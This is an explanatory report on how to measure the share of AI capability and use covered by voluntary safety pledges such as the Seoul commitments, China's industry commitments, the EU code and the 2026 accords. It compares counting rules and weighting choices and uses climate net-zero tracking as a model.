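# Measuring how much of the world's AI capability and use falls under voluntary safety regimes

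## Voluntary safety regimes and three ways of counting who is covered

A voluntary safety regime is a set of public safety pledges that AI developers choose to join or publish. Some are general assurances that a company will test its models before release. Others are detailed policies that describe which dangerous abilities would lead the company to stop work. The first company policies of this kind date from 2023, and governments in Europe, Asia and North America have since sponsored joint declarations. By December 2026, a developer could have signed at least six such arrangements.

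Coverage is the share of some total, called the denominator, that belongs to developers who count as committed. If these developers' models produced 60 of every 100 words that AI systems wrote in a given month, coverage of that month's output would be 60 per cent. A coverage figure depends on which developers count as committed and on the choice of total.

### How AI models are made and used

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its competitors, is a mathematical function that takes in text and calculates what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Computers run the model over enormous quantities of text, compare each prediction with what followed, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Further training on smaller, more carefully chosen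 material teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. Researchers measure the computation used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the largest runs use more than 10^25 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work.

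Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of one, and sellers charge by the token. A company trains a model over some months and then pays for inference every time someone uses it, so a developer's share of the world's training can be quite different from its share of the world's use.

Developers also differ in how they release their models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access through apps and APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to send requests. Routers such as OpenRouter pass requests to many different models through a single API. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish model weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning (further training on new material),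 merging or compressing existing models. Even when a developer has made a safety pledge, it is a separate question whether the pledge covers derivatives of its models.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Most of the pledges concern frontier models, and their exact wording on this point affects the counts.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024) lists sixteen organisations that had agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation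 Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), the only Chinese company.

Four more companies joined in February 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025. The list therefore stands at twenty.

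AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, hosts the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They must describe in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit, and to be open about how it carries out the framework, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

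Two features of the commitments complicate any measurement based on them. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the twenty signatories do not share a common standard. The commitments also apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A small model that Samsung builds for a phone is therefore not covered, even though Samsung signed, and arguably neither is last year's model once newer ones have surpassed it. With most data, the only practical method is to count every model from a signatory as covered, but this overstates what the signatories promised.

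### Companies' own frontier safety policies

A few companies had already published the kind of safety policy that the Seoul signatories promised to publish. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

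Under a typical policy, the company first describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. Microsoft, for instance, rates a model "high" for weapons risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with moderate scientific training who wants to build a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company then tests its models for that ability at set points. If a model has it, the company tightens security around the weights to prevent theft and adds safeguards against misuse before release. Many policies also contain conditions for halting deployment or development, though they vary a good deal in how much they require.

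All twelve companies are Seoul signatories. The eight signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM is a borderline case because, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list on METR's website, it summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a safety framework. An early-2025 copy of that list also has Nvidia among the companies yet to publish, and Nvidia has since done so. Any of the eight could have published a framework during 2026, so twelve is best read as a minimum.

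### China's industry commitments

Alibaba and DeepSeek both signed the Chinese commitments. Neither signed the Seoul ones.

The Chinese text dates from December 2024 and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the full text in English with the names of the first seventeen signatories. Some names are hard to recognise in translation, such as "Beijing DeepQuest" (DeepSeek), "Zero One Everything" (01.AI) and "Shanghai Xiyu" (MiniMax). The list also includes Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, SenseTime, iFlytek and Ant Group. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, confirms that DeepSeek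 joined with sixteen others.

The signatories make six commitments: to appoint someone responsible for safety, with a team under them; to test models with red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its faults) before release or update; to protect training and user data; to secure the hardware and software that models run on; to tell the public what their models can and cannot do; and to carry out safety research. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes from the close overlap with the Seoul commitments, including some identical wording, that the Chinese drafters used them as a model.

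The two texts differ on severe risks. The Chinese one sets no thresholds for intolerable danger, includes no promise to halt, and does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Signatories will "define realistic safety risk baselines", which each can interpret for itself. The текст comes closest to addressing catastrophe in a commitment to study risks in advanced applications such as AI agents, including "uncontrollable elements". On some other matters the Chinese signatories promise more than the Seoul ones. Singer points to fuller provisions on data and infrastructure, and to a line, absent from the Seoul text, on taking safety measures when releasing open-source models. That line is directly relevant to what DeepSeek and Alibaba do.

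The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank behind both documents, released a revised version in Chinese and English on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The security news site Secrss (2025) reproduced it. The revision adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a clause on preventing the abuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios". It doesn't name the scenarios, though they would presumably include weapons. It also drops the earlier phrase about uncontrollable elements, so it is somewhat stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. It still contains no thresholds and no promise to halt.

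It is less clear which companies the revision binds. A network of research bodies produced it, and the published text does not list any companies. The academy said only that it would work with the "signing enterprises" on disclosure and testing. The December 2024 list describes its seventeen companies as the first to sign, so others may have signed since. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, and the phone maker Xiaomi are not among the seventeen. Whether either has signed since matters because both build strong open-weight models, but neither text contains a later list.

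### The EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a different sort of document because it exists to help companies comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it a voluntary tool. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

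Signatories of the safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Euronews, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), counted about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's shorter list of September 2026 has 21 companies that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also includes smaller European and American companies, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow, most of which are unlikely to have a model that the safety chapter applies to. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta declined to sign. Neither Nvidia nor any large Chinese developer is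 on the list.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two newer declarations date from the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* that the companies committed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they reveal.

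The accord is a page long and, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft and Amazon were at the White House but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*. No other company had signed by 3 December, when officials met the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the timetable from that meeting: an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls and a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027. Unlike the Seoul text, the accord has dated steps that outsiders can check, but it has no thresholds and no promise to stop.

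The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Ten companies, six countries and several research groups signed it. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish report drawing on the Canadian government's statement, lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clear responsibility for their developers, and early warning when something goes wrong.

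Developers in particular commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. New signatories can still join, so this list is the most likely of the six to change.

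Another arrangement cannot be included in any count because outsiders have no text or list of members to show what it covers. In August 2026 the US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how it would deal with frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the resulting rules were not public.

### Three ways to count

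A developer is committed under the Seoul count if it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The published-policy count requires it to have published its own frontier safety policy, as recorded in METR's December 2025 list. The any-pledge count requires it to have signed at least one public safety pledge, including China's industry commitments. The table applies all three counts to seventeen developers, chosen for their size or for the popularity of their models.

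| Developer | Seoul | Own policy | Chinese commitments | EU code | White House Accord | Paris Call | Committed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | all three counts |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | all three counts |
| Google | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | all three counts |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | all three counts |
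| Amazon | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | all three counts |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | all three counts |
| xAI (SpaceX) | yes | yes | no | safety chapter | yes | no | all three counts |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | all three counts |
| Mistral | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | Seoul, any-pledge |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | Seoul, any-pledge |
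| MiniMax | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | Seoul, any-pledge |
| Alibaba | no | no | yes | no | no | no | any-pledge |
| DeepSeek | no | no | yes | no | no | no | any-pledge |
| Tencent | no | no | yes | no | no | no | any-pledge |
| ByteDance | no | no | via Volcano Engine | no | no | no | any-pledge |
| Moonshot | no | no | not among first 17 | no | no | no | none |
| Xiaomi | no | no | not among first 17 | no | no | no | none |

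The big American developers count as committed under all three rules, so the choice of rule almost entirely affects Chinese companies and Mistral. Mistral is the oddest case, with three signatures but no policy on METR's list. The published-policy count therefore excludes it, along with Zhipu and MiniMax. A looser rule adds Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, all on the basis of a single document. Moonshot and Xiaomi are not covered under any of the three rules unless they have joined the Chinese commitments without public notice.

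Over the full lists, the published-policy count includes twelve companies and the Seoul count includes twenty. The any-pledge count includes at least fifty: the twenty from Seoul, fourteen more from China, thirteen that signed only the EU code or the code and the Paris Call, and three (Hugging Face, Sakana and Synthesia) that signed only the Paris Call. Counting older pledges, such as the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House before Seoul, would raise the total. But the number of companies is a poor guide to coverage, because most of those added by the any-pledge count are small. Nearly all the compute or use it adds will come from the four large Chinese companies in the table.

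Each count has a flaw. The Seoul list has not changed since February 2025, and eight companies on it had not published the document they promised. The published-policy count at least requires evidence that a company did something after signing. The any-pledge count treats a company that promised to stop in extreme circumstances the same as one that promised to appoint a safety officer, so a reader who cares only about catastrophic risks has good reason to treat it as an upper bound. All three counts give nominal coverage, which assumes that every pledge is equally strong and has been kept. Adjusted coverage reduces that figure to account for weak and broken pledges.

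### Mergers, subsidiaries and hosts

Companies sign pledges and later change their names, are sold or buy one another. The most important case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Under that name, it signed at Seoul, published a policy and signed the safety chapter of the EU code. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced its acquisition of xAI in February 2026. In September, news outlets still reported that Musk had signed the White House Accord for xAI, but the White House described the company at the December meeting as SpaceX.

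SpaceX is not named on the Seoul list, so counting strictly by name would exclude a large developer because of a takeover that did not change its models. The more sensible rule is that a pledge stays with the models and the people who build them until the new owner renounces it. The accord does not test this rule, because Musk signed it months after SpaceX announced the takeover. The rule is an assumption for the Seoul commitments and the EU code, though a mild one.

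Subsidiaries raise the same difficulty in reverse. The signatories on the Chinese list are legal entities. ByteDance signed through its cloud arm, and DeepSeek signed through a Beijing company, although DeepSeek's headquarters are in Hangzhou. Nobody seriously doubts that DeepSeek meant to sign. ByteDance's case is less clear, because the text would let the parent company argue that only the cloud business made a promise. Counting all of ByteDance as committed may therefore overstate the any-pledge count, and the company is large enough for the difference to be noticeable.

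Some signatories also host or sell other developers' models. Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call, runs the main website for downloading open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out models from many developers through their cloud services. A model isn't covered just because a signatory hosts or sells it. Seoul signatories made their promises about "their frontier AI models and systems", so coverage has to be assigned by developer, and a Moonshot model on Hugging Face still counts as Moonshot's.

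### Where voluntary pledges meet binding law

A pledge is voluntary if the developer could lawfully have declined it. The EU code meets this test, since Meta refused to sign and remains free to offer models in Europe. Yet the law already requires much of what the code's signatories promise. The guide *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a way to show compliance with legally binding duties, though the code itself is not binding. Signing is a choice about how to comply, and companies that did not sign have the same duties.

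Those duties began to apply to providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. In late August it sent requests for information to more than thirty companies, including Chinese ones, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the news site Arab48. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply a finding of wrongdoing. Providers that publish their models' weights must still meet the duties on systemic risk. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so the full rules can apply to some of a company's models and not yet to others.

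A developer can therefore be outside every pledge in the table and still answer to European regulators. Low coverage by voluntary regimes does not prove that the remaining models are free of rules, because laws may still apply to them.

In the United States, the overlap between voluntary and legally required conduct affects the published-policy count. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. For the biggest companies within the state's reach, the law therefore made mandatory what METR had recorded as voluntary for two years. All twelve policies on METR's December 2025 list predate the California duty, so each company published before it had to. A policy that first appears in 2026 would need a closer look before it could count as voluntary. The same difficulty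 will extend to New York when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026), and Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

The signatories of the White House Accord expect, or at least allow for, something similar at federal level. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the steps that six companies pledged to take voluntarily would become a legal duty for everyone.

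The line between voluntary commitments and regulation has never been as sharp in China. Singer points out that the academy that drafted the commitments is an arm of the industry ministry, and that a "self-discipline" pledge produced by the same alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may have less freedom to refuse or ignore such a document than a Western company has with the Seoul text, but the any-pledge count treats signatories of either the same way.

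## How the choice of denominator changes the answer

Once a counting rule has settled which developers are committed, a coverage figure still needs a weight for each developer, such as the compute it owns or the tokens its models produce. Coverage is then a weighted average:

coverage = (sum of w(i) × c(i)) ÷ (sum of w(i))

Each developer i has a weight w(i), and c(i) is 1 if the developer is committed and 0 if it is not. The denominator is the sum of all the weights. Adjusted coverage uses the same formula but lets c(i) fall between 0 and 1, so that a weak or half-kept pledge counts only in part.

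Changing a developer's c(i) from 0 to 1 raises coverage by that developer's share of the total. The gap between the Seoul count and the any-pledge count is therefore the combined share of the companies that signed another pledge but not the Seoul text, chiefly Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The larger those four companies' share under a given weight, the more the result depends on whether the Chinese commitments should count.

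Missing data can make a coverage figure very inaccurate. Suppose a dataset gives coverage of 80 per cent but leaves out a quarter of the true total. Real coverage is 85 per cent if all the missing developers are committed and 60 per cent if none is. In general, if the data omit a share u and give coverage C for the rest, true coverage lies between (1 − u) × C and (1 − u) × C + u. Nobody logs what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, so u could be large for any measure of use.

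### An invented example

The three developers in this table are invented, and so are all their figures.

| Developer | Committed? | Share of compute | Share of downloads | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| B | yes | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| C | no | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| **Coverage** | | **95%** | **30%** | **75%** |

Developer A keeps its weights on its own servers, so it has no downloads. Developer C has little compute but gives its models away. Coverage can correctly be reported as 95, 30 or 75 per cent, depending on the column, or as 67 per cent if each developer counts equally.

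Coverage can also change when no company has joined or left. If C's token output triples while A's and B's stay the same, the committed developers produce 75 of every 150 tokens instead of 75 of every 100, so coverage drops from 75 to 50 per cent. To see whether pledges are spreading, an analyst can hold the weights at their starting values and update only the list of committed developers, much as statisticians price a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation.

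### What each weight stands for

**Number of developers.** Counting every developer equally suits risks for which each one is a separate chance of something going wrong, such as a thief stealing model weights. This measure ignores developers' size and depends heavily on which developers are included. Twenty signatories are 80% of a field of 25 but only 4% of a field of 500. Published counts often omit the total number of developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counted "at least 12" companies with frontier safety frameworks in its November update. Without a total, readers can't calculate coverage from that count.

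One possible denominator is the number of frontier models. Most pledges concern these models, and each new one might have a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed. But a company that releases five versions in a year counts five times, and a model with a hundred million users counts the same as one with hardly any.

**Training compute.** Weighting by training compute gives a rough guide to who will first build something dangerous, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But it misses efficiency gains, since a later developer can often match an earlier model with far less compute, partly by training on that model's output.

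**All AI compute.** This denominator counts the chips that run models as well as those that train them. It is a proxy for what a developer could do next, including running many thousands of copies of a model at once. Cloud companies complicate the count because they own chips that other developers use, and the measure gives little weight to dangerous work that needs few chips.

**Capability.** Severe misuse depends on what a model can do, which is a reason to weight developers by capability. But a developer's share of total test scores is meaningless, because it depends on where the scale happens to start. Suppose two developers score 150 and 140. The first has 51.7 per cent of the combined score. Subtracting 100 from both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged but raises the first developer's share to 55.6 per cent. Capability is more useful for measuring how far the best uncommitted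 model lags behind the best committed one.

Download counts reflect developers' loss of control over their models, because a developer cannot take back a downloaded model or stop its new owner from removing the safeguards. But they exclude models that developers keep private, and they treat a tiny model that sorts email the same as one that can write an exploit. They also don't measure use, since a downloaded model may never be used or may be used for years.

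Token counts track how much work models do, and so how many chances there are for bad advice, faulty code and petty fraud. They are a poor measure of the stakes. A programming agent can use millions of tokens on one person's project, which makes its developer seem more important than one whose chatbot answers many short medical questions.

Manipulation and dependence on chatbots are risks to people, so for these risks it is better to weight each developer by its number of users. User counts miss automated use, and a person who uses chatbots from three companies is counted three times.

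**Revenue.** Revenue indicates how far the economy relies on a developer, and companies disclose it more readily than token counts. But it understates the use of models sold at low prices. If C in the invented example charged a fifth of what A and B charge per token, its 25 per cent of tokens would bring in about 6 per cent of revenue, and coverage would be 94 per cent instead of 75. A model that people run for free on their own computers brings in no revenue, so it is not counted.

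The weight should also match what the pledges cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most company frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber abilities and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority address harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation, although several developers added harmful manipulation in 2025. A token share under the published-policy count therefore measures how much of the world's AI use comes from companies with a plan for catastrophes, not the share of everyday harm that companies have promised to prevent. The Chinese commitments fit a token or user weight better because they include clauses on user data and routine testing before each update.

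### When harm grows with use

Whether a share is the right measure depends on how individual contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had usually taken the amount of a public good (something that benefits everybody, such as flood protection) to be the sum of what each person contributes. Sometimes it depends instead on the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

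Harm from ordinary misuse and accidents adds up across all use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that uncommitted developers' models cause ten harmful incidents per billion tokens and that pledges cut this to four. At 75 per cent token coverage, the average rate is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10, or 5.5 incidents per billion tokens. At 30 per cent, it is 8.2. Each additional point of coverage lowers expected harm by the same amount, so token share is the figure a policymaker would want.

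Market shares are also a useful measure for accidents because users don't seek them out. Someone asking a chatbot for tax advice doesn't want bad advice and won't switch models to get it, so better testing at a developer with 60 per cent of the tokens protects 60 per cent of the traffic. Most people who use AI mean no harm, so accidents account for much of what can go wrong, and critics who dismiss market shares as irrelevant ignore this.

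The calculation assumes that pledges reduce the rate of harm about equally at each committed developer. But a promise to halt development at some distant danger threshold may not reduce the harm from bad tax advice.

### When the weakest link decides

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* repeats Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, an island whose people build dykes against the sea. The lowest dyke determines how well they are protected. Similarly, a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model that will answer him.

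Suppose that developers A and B have made safety commitments and own 95 per cent of the compute, while C has made no commitments. The best models of A, B and C score 100, 90 and 80 on an invented scale. If useful help with a pathogen begins at a score of 75, C's model can give it, and the 95 per cent coverage does not protect against someone who chooses C. If such help begins at a score of 95, compute coverage is the same, but only A's model can give it. A has safeguards, so the pledges work until an uncommitted developer catches up.

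For this kind of risk, the useful figures are the score of the best uncommitted model and how long uncommitted models take to match the committed leaders. Once an uncommitted developer publishes a model's weights, the first figure can't fall below that model's score. If C signs a pledge next year, its c(i) becomes 1 and every share improves, but copies of the model it has already published remain on other people's computers. A worst-case measure therefore has to include every model that developers have ever released.

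A low share can also cause needless alarm. In the example, only 30 per cent of downloads are covered, but if C's 70 per cent are mostly small models that score 40, very few of those downloads bring anyone closer to making a pathogen.

The dyke comparison is imperfect because water always finds the lowest point, whereas an attacker also needs skill, materials and the luck not to be caught, and may not know which model to use. Defenders also have AI. If the strongest model finds a flaw in widely used software and its developer gets the flaw fixed, everyone benefits, including people who have never used that model. This is an example of Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. A review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives a purer example, in which one country that can deflect an asteroid protects the whole planet. The review places weakest-link goods at the opposite extreme because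 they need every country to cooperate. Cyber risk probably has some of both, so having careful developers control a large share of capable models helps even when one careless developer remains outside the safety regime.

Some severe risks arise inside the developer, before any user is involved. If five uncommitted companies are each training models near the frontier, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of one, the chance that at least one company does so is about 10 per cent a year. Making the committed companies ten times larger would greatly raise compute coverage without changing that 10 per cent. For this risk, the number of developers outside the pledges is more useful to know than their share of the total.

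### Users who go elsewhere

A refusal prevents harm only if the person refused gives up. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse AI and, in line with the invented token shares, 750 of them start with a model from a committed developer. Those models refuse 90 per cent of them, or 675 people. If 80 per cent of those refused then get help from an uncommitted model, 540 still succeed. The pledges therefore stop 135 of the 1,000 people, although they cover 75 per cent of tokens.

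The share stopped is s × r × (1 − d), where s is coverage, r is the refusal rate and d is the proportion of refused users who find help elsewhere. The result depends mostly on d, which surely varies with the motive. A professional criminal has a strong reason to keep looking, but a teenager who wants an insulting picture of a classmate may lose interest after one refusal. If only one in ten refused users found help elsewhere, the pledges in the example would stop about 608 people, not far below what coverage suggests.

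The result also depends on the capability gap. If the uncommitted model is only half as useful for the purpose, the 540 people who switched to it and the 250 who started there each do half as much harm. The pledges then remove about 46 per cent of the total harm instead of 13.5 per cent. Even if every refused user switched, the pledges would still reduce harm while uncommitted developers lagged behind committed ones, but the reduction would shrink to zero as the lag closed.

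Displacement would be hard to see in the data. Refused requests make up a small part of all traffic, so 540 people changing models would barely alter the token shares or the measured coverage. Climate economists call the equivalent problem leakage, which happens when a factory moves from a country with strict rules to one without them and its emissions move with it.

### How climate researchers count pledges

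Climate policy has an established practice for measuring pledges as shares. The Net Zero Tracker is a database run by Oxford Net Zero, the NewClimate Institute and two other research groups. It records which governments and large companies have a net-zero target, meaning they aim to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emit. The researchers then weight the national targets by emissions, GDP (adjusted for price differences) and population.

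Straub, Smit and colleagues found in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* that 137 of 198 national governments, or 69 per cent by number, had a net zero target in September 2025. The table compares their three weighted shares with those in Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2022*. The 2024 column is calculated by adding the falls that Straub and colleagues reported back to their 2025 shares.

| Weight | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
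|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| GDP | 91% | 93% | 77% |
| Population | 80% | 88% | 79% |

Coverage fell in 2025 mainly because the United States abandoned its target. Losing one government in 198 makes almost no difference to the share of governments covered, but the US economy is very large, so GDP coverage fell furthest. GDP had given the highest of the three shares in 2022, and population gives the highest now. The American exit cannot explain the whole fall in population coverage, because the country has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. Part of the rest may come from the tracker's own rules, since in 2025 its staff began to review countries they had previously counted on the basis of a 2019 declaration, the Climate Ambition Alliance.

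The three climate shares for 2025 are within five points of one another because countries with large economies also tend to have large populations and high emissions. AI developers' positions vary much more from one measure to another. A company can lead the world in compute and have no downloads, as A does in the invented example, so a single headline percentage would hide far more for AI than for climate.

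The emissions share also has a justification that most AI weights lack. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so climate harm depends on total emissions, as in Hirshleifer's sum, and the emissions that no target covers are a fair measure of the remaining problem. A similar argument can be made for the token share as a measure of everyday AI harms, but no comparable measure exists for the risk from a single dangerous model.

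How strictly targets are counted has changed the climate figures far more than the choice of weight has. The tracker's main shares include targets that governments are still only discussing. The Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026) lists 39 countries with a target in national law, 59 with one in a policy document, 16 with one in a declaration, and 19 that have only proposed one, so the number of committed countries ranges from 39 to 133 depending on the rule. A separate project with its own rule, Climate Action Tracker's *CAT net zero target evaluations* (2025), counted around 145 countries and close to 77 per cent of emissions in October 2025, only three points from Straub and colleagues' figure. Requiring a good plan made a far greater difference in 2021, when the University of Oxford's *80% of world economy now aiming for net zero* put emissions coverage at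 77 per cent for all national targets and 5 per cent for strong commitments with clear plans. The share covered by AI safety pledges could well shrink in the same way under adjusted coverage.

The share of the tracker's companies with targets depends on whether they are weighted by revenue and on which ones are included. In 2025, 63 per cent of the publicly listed companies it follows, drawn from the Forbes Global 2000 list, had targets. These companies earned 70 per cent of the list's revenue, so larger companies were somewhat more likely to have made a pledge. More than half of the 100 large private companies it follows had no target. A measure based only on listed companies would therefore overstate the share of all businesses with targets, and AI data that overrepresent well-known developers could easily overstate the share covered by voluntary safety regimes.

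Deciding whose pledge covers whom is as difficult for countries as it is for ByteDance and its cloud subsidiary. Nineteen American states kept net zero targets after the federal government dropped its own, and Straub and colleagues calculate that including them would raise GDP coverage from 77 to 83 per cent. The Net Zero Tracker leaves the states out of its headline figures but reports the higher figure alongside. By July 2026 its home page put that higher figure at 84 per cent or more, and listed 139 countries and 1,277 companies with targets. Estimates of AI coverage could treat doubtful signatories the same way, leaving them out of the main figure and noting how much they would add.

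Net Zero Tracker's *Methodology* (2024) fixes in advance the list of who could have made a pledge, and this is the part of the method most worth copying. The list covers every party to the UN climate convention, every region of the 25 largest emitters, every city of more than 500,000 people and the 2,000 largest listed companies, whether or not they have a target. A second person checks every entry, and in an earlier version of the database the two coders agreed in 94 per cent of cases. Nobody maintains a comparable register of AI developers. METR's list, for example, starts from the companies that have published policies, and a router's logs include only the developers whose models it carries. Anyone who measures AI coverage has to list the developers first, and each uncommitted developer they overlook makes coverage look higher than it is.

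## Chip data: the computing capacity that committed developers own and use

Outsiders can estimate a world total better for chips than for any other part of AI, because a few companies design nearly all the processors in AI data centres and most of them publish their revenue. Since the total comes from sales, it includes the chips of developers that appear on no register. Two datasets from the research organisation Epoch AI build on these accounts. *AI Chip Owners* covers who holds the chips, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers how much capacity five leading developers can use.

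### From sales figures to H100-equivalents

Nvidia chips make up most of the total. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue, uses the company's comments to investors to divide it among chip models, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number of chips. It uses much the same method for AMD and for Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, the TPUs. It relies on Amazon's disclosures for Amazon's chips and on outside estimates for Huawei's.

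The next step converts the chips into H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)

Peak speed here means the largest number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform in a second. The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak speed of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

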